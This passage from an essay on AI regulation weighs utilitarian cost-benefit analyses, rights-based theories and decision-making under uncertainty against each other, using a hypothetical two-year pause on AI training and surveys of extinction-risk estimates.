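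Bostrom treats 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative estimate. He estimates that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁴ years of life if humanity settles other star systems and minds can run on computers. He concludes that anyone with an impersonal concern for humanity should give very high priority to reducing existential risk. As a rule of thumb, he proposes maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

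The argument depends on the premise that it is a great loss if future people never exist, which many people reject. It can also require too much of living people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a government that accepted the premise would have reason to impose extreme sacrifices on them for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents would live apart from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. They think no democratic government could sustain such a policy.

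Unpopularity alone does not make a policy illegitimate in the normative sense. But Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care especially about the long-term future have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Their view departs somewhat from strict utilitarianism, which would give those preferences weight only as far as they affect welfare.

### Cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

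Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

They begin with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. From these they derive a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. The chance per decade is about 1.85%. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. These are informed guesses. Johannes Kattan, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for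 future generations* (2022), warns that putting numbers on such risks does not mean anyone has a reliable statistical analysis of them.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

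Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five out of nine people, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that the government pays at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting by 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. They consider less cautious assumptions more realistic, and these give a much larger benefit:

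| | Cautious assumptions | Less cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | about $1.60 | about $20 |

The evidence is strongest for the pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. AI safety and governance account for no more than $10 billion of the package, and their benefit is harder to estimate because there has been no AI catastrophe to base an estimate on.

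Shulman and Thornley also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on Bostrom's reasoning. Governments would fund the most effective measures first, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. For example, suppose engineered pathogens pose a 1% existential risk, and that safer research and wastewater monitoring would each halve it. The first measure would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the second only 0.25.

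Some projects, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

### A worked example

The same method applies to rules that restrict companies. Suppose a US rule on AI training would cost $500 billion, including the cost of delayed products, and would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The country has about 340 million people, and its regulators value a statistical life at $10 million.

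- Expected deaths prevented: 0.001 × 340 million = 340,000
- Benefit: 340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion
- Net benefit: $3.4 trillion − $0.5 trillion = $2.9 trillion

The rule passes easily. Even if the regulator valued each life at only $7 million and discounted the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit would be worth about $1.2 trillion. That figure also excludes everyone in other countries and all future generations.

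However, the example applies the value of a statistical life to a risk reduction of one in 1,000, although the value is meant for risks of around one in 10,000. The calculation values this reduction at $10,000 per person, or $40,000 for a family of four, which is more than many families could pay. The rule costs only about $1,500 per person, so it could pass a cost-benefit test with a much lower value per life. The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a more serious weakness, because nobody can measure how far a rule reduces the chance of extinction.

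### Jones's models of growth and extinction

The example treats the cost of regulation as known, but the largest cost may be the growth that AI would have produced. The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares that growth with the danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, a society chooses how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. When the society stops using AI, both the growth and the risk end. It should continue as long as

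g ≥ δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at 6 to begin with. The first year of AI is therefore worth having, since a gain of 10% exceeds a loss of 1% × 6 = 6%. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable compared with extra consumption, so v rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

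The stopping date depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the society should use AI for 40 years. People would then consume about 55 times as much as at the start, but would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before, the society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, it should not start using AI under either assumption.

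Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. A society that expects AI to reduce death rates substantially should therefore tolerate a much higher risk of extinction, even on the more cautious assumption about wealth.

The two standards conflict over the 40-year result. A utilitarian who accepts the model's assumptions has to recommend taking a one-in-three chance of killing the entire population to make people richer. A state that knowingly did so could hardly claim to be fulfilling its duty to protect life. But the model includes only two options, using AI or stopping, and real governments can also pay to make AI safer.

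In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones observes that the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones models, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of national output every year on reducing AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

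One percent of US output is roughly $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI over a decade. Jones's result depends on how much safer spending can make AI, and if it could not make AI any safer, the right amount to spend would be zero.

### How the same standard can count against regulation

A welfare-maximising standard has no built-in preference for caution. Suppose the rule in the worked example would also delay by a year new medicines that would prevent 400,000 American deaths annually. At $10 million per life, the delay would cost $4 trillion, more than the $3.4 trillion the rule is worth. A utilitarian should then oppose the rule, even though it makes extinction less likely.

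In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, McGinnis (2022) opposes AI regulation on similar grounds, arguing that it would sacrifice progress to guard against risks that are neither imminent nor probable. Regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would obstruct useful work. If only democracies restricted themselves, hostile states might overtake them and threaten their security. An international ban would not solve this problem, because governments could not verify that others were obeying it. McGinnis would instead subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which would also teach researchers more about the dangers.

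The claim that the risks are not imminent was already doubtful in 2022. Shulman and Thornley report that AI was progressing faster than forecast, with results on two of four benchmarks in June 2022 falling outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely ten months earlier. AI has advanced much further since then.

Regulation can be justified on welfare grounds even if a catastrophe is improbable. In the worked example, reducing the probability by 0.1 percentage points was enough to justify a cost of $500 billion. McGinnis's stronger argument is that regulation would not achieve even a small reduction. If officials restrict the wrong research, or if the research moves abroad, the public bears the cost and remains in as much danger as before. This is a serious objection to bans on particular lines of research. It has less force against limits on the largest training runs, because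 they need data centres, which are much harder to hide than ideas.

McGinnis and the supporters of regulation may therefore share a standard but disagree about what regulators can do. Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis, including Cass Sunstein, also make exceptions for certain catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The two sides are closer on public funding, since the safety research that Shulman and Thornley recommend could qualify for the subsidies that McGinnis prefers to regulation.

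## Views that combine rights and welfare

Many philosophers think a legitimate rule must take account of both rights and total welfare, but they disagree about when one should give way to the other. Vöneky takes account of both when she accepts other ethical approaches that are compatible with human rights.

### Rights as limits on the pursuit of welfare

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised both utilitarian and rights-based theories in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), which Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*. Hart largely accepted the main modern objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons. A woman can sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. A government that hurts one person to spare another a greater pain cannot justify it in the same way, because nobody experiences the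 combined total. Hart also doubted that utilitarianism is as egalitarian as its defenders believe. Even if everyone's pleasures count equally, a society where a few people are extremely happy and many suffer can have the same total happiness as one where everyone is fairly content.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick started from the same objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and concluded that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Suppose a sheriff could stop a mob from murdering five people by handing over one innocent man. If he aimed to minimise violations of the right not to be killed, he should hand the man over. Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. Under a side constraint, the sheriff must refuse, even though the mob will then kill the five.

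Within these limits, people may pursue welfare as they like. But Nozick thought the state may only protect negative rights, including property rights, and enforce contracts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, this rules out using state power to redistribute income or to protect people from harming themselves. Such a government could stop a company from poisoning a river, but it could not tax the public to pay for medical research.

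Nozick argued that no "social entity" gains when one person loses for the sake of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in such an entity. She can hold that it is rational to reduce harm wherever it occurs, and that prudence about one's own life is a special case of this. In *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005), Eric Mack offers Nozick a better argument. First, a person does not have to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome. Second, other people may not stop her from using that freedom, even if stopping her would serve the overall good.

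Hart thought that the separateness of persons supports much less than Nozick claimed. Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, but a taxpayer still chooses whether to work and what work to do. Taking part of someone's income to relieve severe suffering is also very different from taking one of their vital organs. Hart also asked why basic rights should cover only non-interference, when people need education and resources to shape their own lives. Richard Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". People may be entitled to refuse some sacrifices for the common good without being entitled to refuse all of them.

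Hart was equally critical of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who saw rights as correcting a flaw in majority voting and utilitarian calculation. Dworkin considered both procedures unfair when they count people's preferences about how others should live, such as a wish to keep homosexuality illegal. In Dworkin's view, a liberty becomes a right when such preferences are likely to defeat it. Hart replied that rights would then disappear as a society became more tolerant. He added that people also suppress speech because they think it endangers their own prosperity or security, which is a preference about their own lives. Public support for stopping AI research could rest on the same kind of fear, and Dworkin's argument would then give researchers no right to continue.

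Hart concluded that some liberties are "too precious to be put at the mercy of numbers". Their defenders have to argue directly that these liberties matter more than gains in general welfare, but Hart did not work out how much more.

### Rules justified by their effects

John Stuart Mill derived rights from welfare. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that a right is something society ought to defend a person in having, and that the only reason for this is general utility. He thought security matters so much to everything else in life that ordinary gains cannot outweigh it. But he allowed exceptions, and thought it may be a duty to steal medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him work. Williams, in *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, notes that Mill's writings support different interpretations, and scholars still disagree about whether he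 judged individual acts by their effects or only general rules.

Later rule utilitarians, including Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker, ask which moral code would have the best effects if most people accepted it, and then whether that code permits a particular act. The best code would forbid surgeons to kill one patient and use his organs to save five, because of the public fear that Goodin describes. The ban would apply even if nobody would ever discover the killing. Hooker's code also includes a duty to prevent disaster, which can override its other rules.

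Rule utilitarians thus choose rules for their effects on welfare, and officials then follow them without recalculating those effects in each case. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. If rule utilitarians respond by adding an exception for every such case, they end up with a single rule, to maximise welfare.

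The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested a solution in a 1978 essay that Nino also reprints. During a drought, a village limits each household to one bucket of water a day. Dudley learns that some water will be left over and wants to use it on the flowers in the public garden. If the rule exists only to make the water last, nobody has a reason to object. Scanlon suggests that the rule may also distribute control over the well among the households, in which case Dudley should perhaps tell the others about the surplus and let them decide together. The rule then has some force even when breaking it would do more good, but it is not absolute, since people should take more than one bucket if the pump house is on fire.

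For Scanlon, a right generally rests on three claims:

1. Without the right, people or institutions would behave in a certain way.
2. The results would be unacceptable, partly because they would be unfair or unequal.
3. The right would lead to a different outcome.

Scanlon does not count a restriction as a violation if it contradicts the usual wording of a right but does not bring back the danger described in the first claim. He also accepts that a right can give way when something more important is at stake.

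### Counting rights among the goals

In "Rights and Agency" (1982), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a "goal rights system", which counts the fulfilment of rights as good in itself when comparing outcomes. In his example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. Ali's friend Donna can find out where the attack will happen only by breaking into Charles's office. The utilitarian total could favour the beating if the gang is large enough and enjoys violence enough. Treating rights as side constraints, which people may not violate even to prevent worse violations, rules out the beating but also forbids Donna to break in. Sen's approach lets her weigh Charles's privacy against Ali's safety and conclude that the break-in is justified.

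Sen's view resembles the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected, and it seems to allow the sheriff to hand over the innocent man. Sen could reply that a person who would have to commit a murder can reasonably regard the result as worse than an onlooker would, so he does not have to treat his own act as equivalent to a murder by someone else. But Sen did not say how much weight each right should have against other rights or against welfare, so when a right may be violated depends on the weights that each person chooses.

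### Rights that give way at a threshold

Threshold deontology treats rights as side constraints until the stakes are high enough. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore compares a right to a dam. Bad consequences build up behind it and have no effect until they spill over the top. Nozick left room for this view in a footnote, where he said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

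The simplest version sets one threshold for every right. A more plausible version makes the threshold rise with the harm to the victim:

T = k × h,

where T is the number of deaths an official must prevent, h is the harm to the victim as a fraction of a death, and k is a multiple greater than 1. If k is 1,000, the official may kill one person only to save at least 1,000. If a week's detention is a thousandth as bad as death, the official may detain someone to save a single life.

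The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any such number is arbitrary and has strange results. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a bomb threatens 999 people in a building. An official may not kill an innocent person to stop it, but may do so if one more person walks in. A defender can reply that many useful concepts have vague boundaries. Some people are clearly bald, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. This may explain why nobody can state the threshold exactly, but it does not help a regulator whose case falls in the vague area.

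Sanchez, a political blogger, sees the move away from absolute constraints as a problematic concession. An absolute constraint may require someone to let millions die rather than inflict pain on one person. That is repugnant, but it is at least coherent if morality is about how an agent treats each individual. If the constraint instead gives way when enough people are at stake, its defender has to explain why the number of people did not count below that threshold.

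A few philosophers still defend absolute rights. In a 1981 essay in Nino's anthology, Alan Gewirth imagines terrorists who will destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth argues that the man must refuse, and that the terrorists would be responsible for the deaths. This argument is less helpful when the danger comes from an accident, because there may be no wrongdoer to hold responsible.

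### Tasioulas's pluralism

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) rejects the idea that any single standard could govern AI. He suspects that preference-based utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, is close to a default position among leading figures in AI. His main example is Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

Tasioulas thinks the objections to this theory are fatal. If enough bloodthirsty Romans wanted to watch a few Christians being fed to lions, their preferences could outweigh those of the Christians. Preferences can also reflect racism or false information, and people living under oppression may have learned to want very little. Ethics therefore has to consider what people should want. The lion example is an objection to every form of utilitarianism, but the problem of bad preferences affects only those that define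 welfare as getting what one wants.

Tasioulas proposes a plurality of values instead of a single standard, including friendship, achievement, justice and charity, which cannot be measured on a common scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the best possible career for them, because several others may be no worse. He thinks the same is true of many policies. He also argues that human rights cannot be the single standard, because they do not cover all of AI's environmental effects, or values such as mercy, which nobody has a right to.

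Tasioulas also values procedures apart from their results. A cancer patient may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. But a convicted criminal has reason to object to a robot judge even if its sentences are less biased, because it is not a fellow citizen and cannot be held to account. Tasioulas also values participation in decisions. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would give people pleasure, but not thereby good lives. He leaves many choices about AI to democratic decision, with no guarantee that one option is best.

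### A two-year pause

One case can test all these views. Suppose every country with an advanced AI industry agrees to stop training more capable models for two years. Assume the pause lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, delays medical advances by two years and prevents some researchers from doing the experiments they want.

With about eight billion people alive, the pause saves 80 million lives in expectation. If the delayed medicine would have prevented 5 million deaths a year, the pause leads to 10 million deaths and is clearly worthwhile on a simple count. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would have prevented almost all of these deaths, the pause leads to about 124 million deaths and a utilitarian should oppose it. The pause saves as many lives as it loses if AI would have prevented 40 million deaths a year.

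### Bostrom's calculations on timing

Unlike his 2013 argument about future lives, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today, and it reaches very different conclusions. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life, compared with never launching it, if

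(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

A government can also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom derives the delay that gives existing people the most years of life:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk of extinction, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

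| Initial risk | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile when research is very slow, unless the initial risk is extreme, and a short wait is enough when research is very fast.

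In more elaborate versions of the model, the best delay is longer if additional years of life are worth less to people who already expect many, and shorter if the old, the sick and the poor get priority. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. On this reasoning, a two-year pause could be valuable at that point but wasteful much earlier.

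Bostrom also warns that a pause could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent, or enforcing it could make the world more totalitarian. He says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

The conclusion depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to about 33%. An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggested that accepting a risk of a few percent might be reasonable for humanity. It also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival would have reason to accept even more risk.

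In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model implies that older people generally have more reason than younger ones to want superintelligence soon, but Häggström considers the danger too great.

The calculation also leaves out future generations. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned to include an analysis focused on minimising existential risk but set it aside. He showed in 2003 that, when future people count, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. A utilitarian therefore has to decide whose welfare counts before judging whether to support a pause.

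### Research, medicine and emergency powers

Human rights law protects interests on both sides of this conflict. Article 15 of the covenant on economic and social rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. A patient whose treatment arrives two years late could therefore object to the pause on grounds of rights as well as welfare.

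Such an objection would probably fail. States have to realise the right progressively, as far as their resources allow, so nobody has an immediate claim to a medicine that does not exist. Article 4 of the same covenant lets governments limit its rights by law to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", if the limits are compatible with the nature of the rights. The UN committee that monitors the covenant also endorsed precaution in its 2020 general comment on science. The right to benefit from science still strengthens the case for exemptions. A government that stopped work on medical AI with no plausible link to extinction would struggle to show that the restriction was necessary. Patients in the United States could not rely on this right, because the country is not a party to the covenant.

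The researchers' complaint is also uncertain to succeed, because freedom of research is a qualified right and the possible harm is extreme.

A government might instead declare an emergency. Article 4 of the covenant on civil and political rights lets a state suspend some rights when an emergency "threatens the life of the nation". The government must proclaim the emergency officially, notify the other parties and do only what the situation strictly requires. It may suspend freedom of expression, and with it freedom of research, but never the right to life, freedom of thought or the bans on torture and slavery. The covenant thus treats some rights as threshold deontology would and others, such as the right not to be tortured, as absolute side constraints.

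Under human rights law, a state can treat a threat as an emergency before people die. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although no comparable attack had yet happened there. It still ruled against detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial, because the policy discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and British citizens.

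Emergency measures must be temporary, so a two-year pause could qualify much more easily than a permanent ban. The UN Human Rights Committee has also said that governments should not suspend rights when ordinary limits on those rights are sufficient. Ordinary limits are probably sufficient for a restriction on very large training runs.

### What each view implies for the pause

Under Nozick's side constraints, delaying the medicine wrongs nobody, because patients have no right to discoveries that other people have not made. If the training threatened nobody's rights, the government could not forbid it, however much welfare a pause would produce. But training that might kill everyone imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Nozick thought a state could forbid sufficiently risky activities if it compensated the people disadvantaged by the ban, so he could accept a pause on these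 terms. He also recognised how hard it is to say what probability of harm is small enough to impose on someone. A ban on imposing any risk would outlaw driving, so we need a threshold of probability to decide whether side constraints permit the pause.

A rule utilitarian would first ask what powers governments should have in general. A power to stop dangerous training, with a time limit and independent review, would probably do more good than unrestricted research or unrestricted official discretion. The level of risk that should trigger this power would still depend on welfare. Scanlon's account is more definite about research. It protects scientific freedom partly because officials would otherwise suppress findings they dislike. A limit on the size of training runs, whatever their subject, creates little danger of such suppression and may not violate the right. A ban on publishing evidence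 about AI risk would be much harder to defend.

Under Sen's approach, the case for the pause depends largely on which deaths count as failures to fulfil a right. The pause has a strong advantage if only deaths caused by AI count, but it loses much of that advantage if a preventable death from disease also leaves a right to health unfulfilled. Sen's broad view of rights, which includes what people are actually able to do, favours counting both. The result then depends on the numbers in the original comparison and on the weight given to freedom of research.

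Tasioulas's pluralism is clearer about who should decide than about what they should decide. A one-year pause and a three-year pause with medical exemptions might be equally defensible, but citizens could object if a few companies or experts made the choice alone, even if they chose well.

Threshold deontologists can easily justify the pause's limit on researchers, since it is mild and the stakes are enormous. It is harder for them to say whether the benefits of continuing could justify exposing everyone to the additional risk. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked the world's population. Bostrom could reply that some sick people who would gladly have taken the chance would also die because of a pause.

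Suppose that continuing AI development would save 124 million lives through better medicine but cause 80 million expected deaths through the risk of extinction. The lives saved are 1.55 times the expected deaths, so a utilitarian who counts lives should oppose a pause. A threshold deontologist who requires the lives saved to be ten times the expected deaths should support a pause, while one who requires only 1.5 times should oppose it. All three can agree on every fact, and threshold deontology does not determine which multiple is correct.

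## Deciding when the consequences of AI cannot be predicted

Vöneky argues that a utilitarian standard needs numbers that nobody has. Nobody can say how likely criminals are to misuse an AI system that does not exist yet, or how much harm they would do with it. The benefits of basic research are just as hard to estimate. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought that number theory had no practical use, but it now underlies the encryption that protects online payments. A regulator estimating the field's benefits at the time would have missed most of its value.

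In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year from records of many earlier fires. No such records exist for human extinction, so every estimate of its probability depends heavily on judgement.

### Estimates of the risk of extinction

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts conducted in May and June 2026. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked AI systems one of the questions from the 2023 survey.

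| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 other AI researchers | 2023 | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
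| Expert panel, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% |

The 2026 panel is the most recent group of human experts, but it estimated the risk of a disaster that kills more than 10% of people, not the risk of extinction. Its members' estimates for extinction should be lower, because such a disaster could leave survivors.

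The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. Among the 1,321 researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. The wording of the question also matters. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers who were asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. In an extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

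Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event put the risk at around 50% before the discussion. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are probably more worried than average.

The language models' estimates vary much less than the researchers' do, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is only weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models produced higher estimates, but that does not show that they understand the danger better.

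In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Nobody has calculated them from past cases, but a government that ignores them still has to decide what to do. If it does nothing, it is treating the risk as negligible, and it has no data to support that judgment either.

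### How much the exact probability matters

The $500 billion rule on AI training discussed earlier cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose instead that it halves the risk, whatever the risk is. With 340 million Americans and $10 million for each statistical life, its benefit is

½ × p × 340 million × $10 million = p × $1,700 trillion,

where p is the risk without the rule. If p is 0.01%, the benefit is $170 billion and the rule fails. If p is 1%, the benefit is $17 trillion and the rule passes easily. The answer changes at a risk of about 0.03%.

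Every median for extinction in the table is well above that. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the rule is worth about $6.5 trillion. A superforecaster's and a typical AI researcher's estimates of the risk could therefore differ by a factor of 13, and both people could support the rule. Vöneky's objection is weaker in cases like this, where a rough estimate is enough.

The disagreement about the level of risk matters more when the effect of the rule is in doubt. If the rule removes only 1% of the risk instead of half, it is worth about $130 billion on the superforecasters' estimate and $1.7 trillion on the researchers' median of 5%, so whether it passes depends on which estimate regulators use. They would need to know how dangerous AI is and also how well the rule works, which a survey about extinction cannot measure.

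A utilitarian who trusts all 1,321 researchers equally should use the mean of their estimates, 16.2%, rather than the median, because expected value gives weight to every estimate, including the very high ones. Using the mean makes the rule more than three times as valuable as using the median would.

### Acting on uncertain probabilities

Many utilitarians reply that they do not need known odds. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the American statistician Leonard Savage treated probabilities as degrees of belief, revealed by the bets a person would accept. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if she assigned a probability to every outcome and maximised expected value. A doctor facing a new disease has no statistics on it, but she still has to choose a treatment, and her choice reflects what she thinks is likely.

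If probability is a degree of confidence, the probability of extinction can always be quantified, because an official can always state how confident she is. But one official can consistently believe that the risk is 0.01% and another that it is 10%, so consistency does not make an estimate accurate. This is a particular problem for legitimacy, because a company that has to stop its research can ask why it should be bound by one official's guess and not the other's.

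Giving a single probability may also imply more knowledge than anyone has. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns in 1961. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while the second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because anyone who thought red was unlikely there should prefer that urn when betting on black. It may be more honest to give a range for the chance of drawing red from the second urn.

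An official can do the same with AI. Suppose she thinks that the risk of extinction lies between 0.01% and 1%, and that the $500 billion rule would halve it. The expected losses, including the cost of the rule, are:

| | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $340 billion | $34 trillion |
| Rule | $670 billion | $17.5 trillion |

A cautious official compares the worst figure in each row and adopts the rule. An official who acts only when a rule is better across the whole range has no reason to adopt or reject this one. Officials cannot choose between these approaches using only the principle that welfare should be as great as possible. They also need a view about how much caution a government owes its citizens.

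Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005), applies when an outcome would be catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a probability. Under the principle, they should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Sunstein limits the principle to these cases because maximin can be absurd elsewhere. In an example from the economist John Harsanyi, someone in New York is offered a much better job in Chicago. Under maximin, she should turn it down because the plane might crash. Sunstein's principle does not apply to her because the probability of a crash is known and tiny.

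Sunstein also wants regulators to consider what precautions cost and whether they create new dangers. The second condition is difficult to meet for AI. If training continues, the worst outcome is that AI kills everyone. If it stops, the worst outcome might be that an engineered pandemic kills everyone because nobody had the AI that could have produced a vaccine in time. Maximin gives no reason to prefer one policy over another when their worst outcomes are the same. It more clearly supports measures that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, such as a temporary limit on the few largest training runs.

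The anti-catastrophe principle also departs from utilitarianism as usually understood, because only the worst outcome counts under maximin. Policies are still judged by their effects on people, but the best policy is not always the one with the greatest expected total welfare.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

The philosopher James Lenman raised a broader difficulty in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), which is that the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of an act's total consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Nobody could have foreseen this, but if an act is right only when its total consequences are best, the bandit may have acted very wrongly. Most acts have similarly unforeseeable effects. Delaying a stranger by a minute can change when she conceives,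 and therefore which child she has, and that child's descendants will affect the world for as long as humanity lasts.

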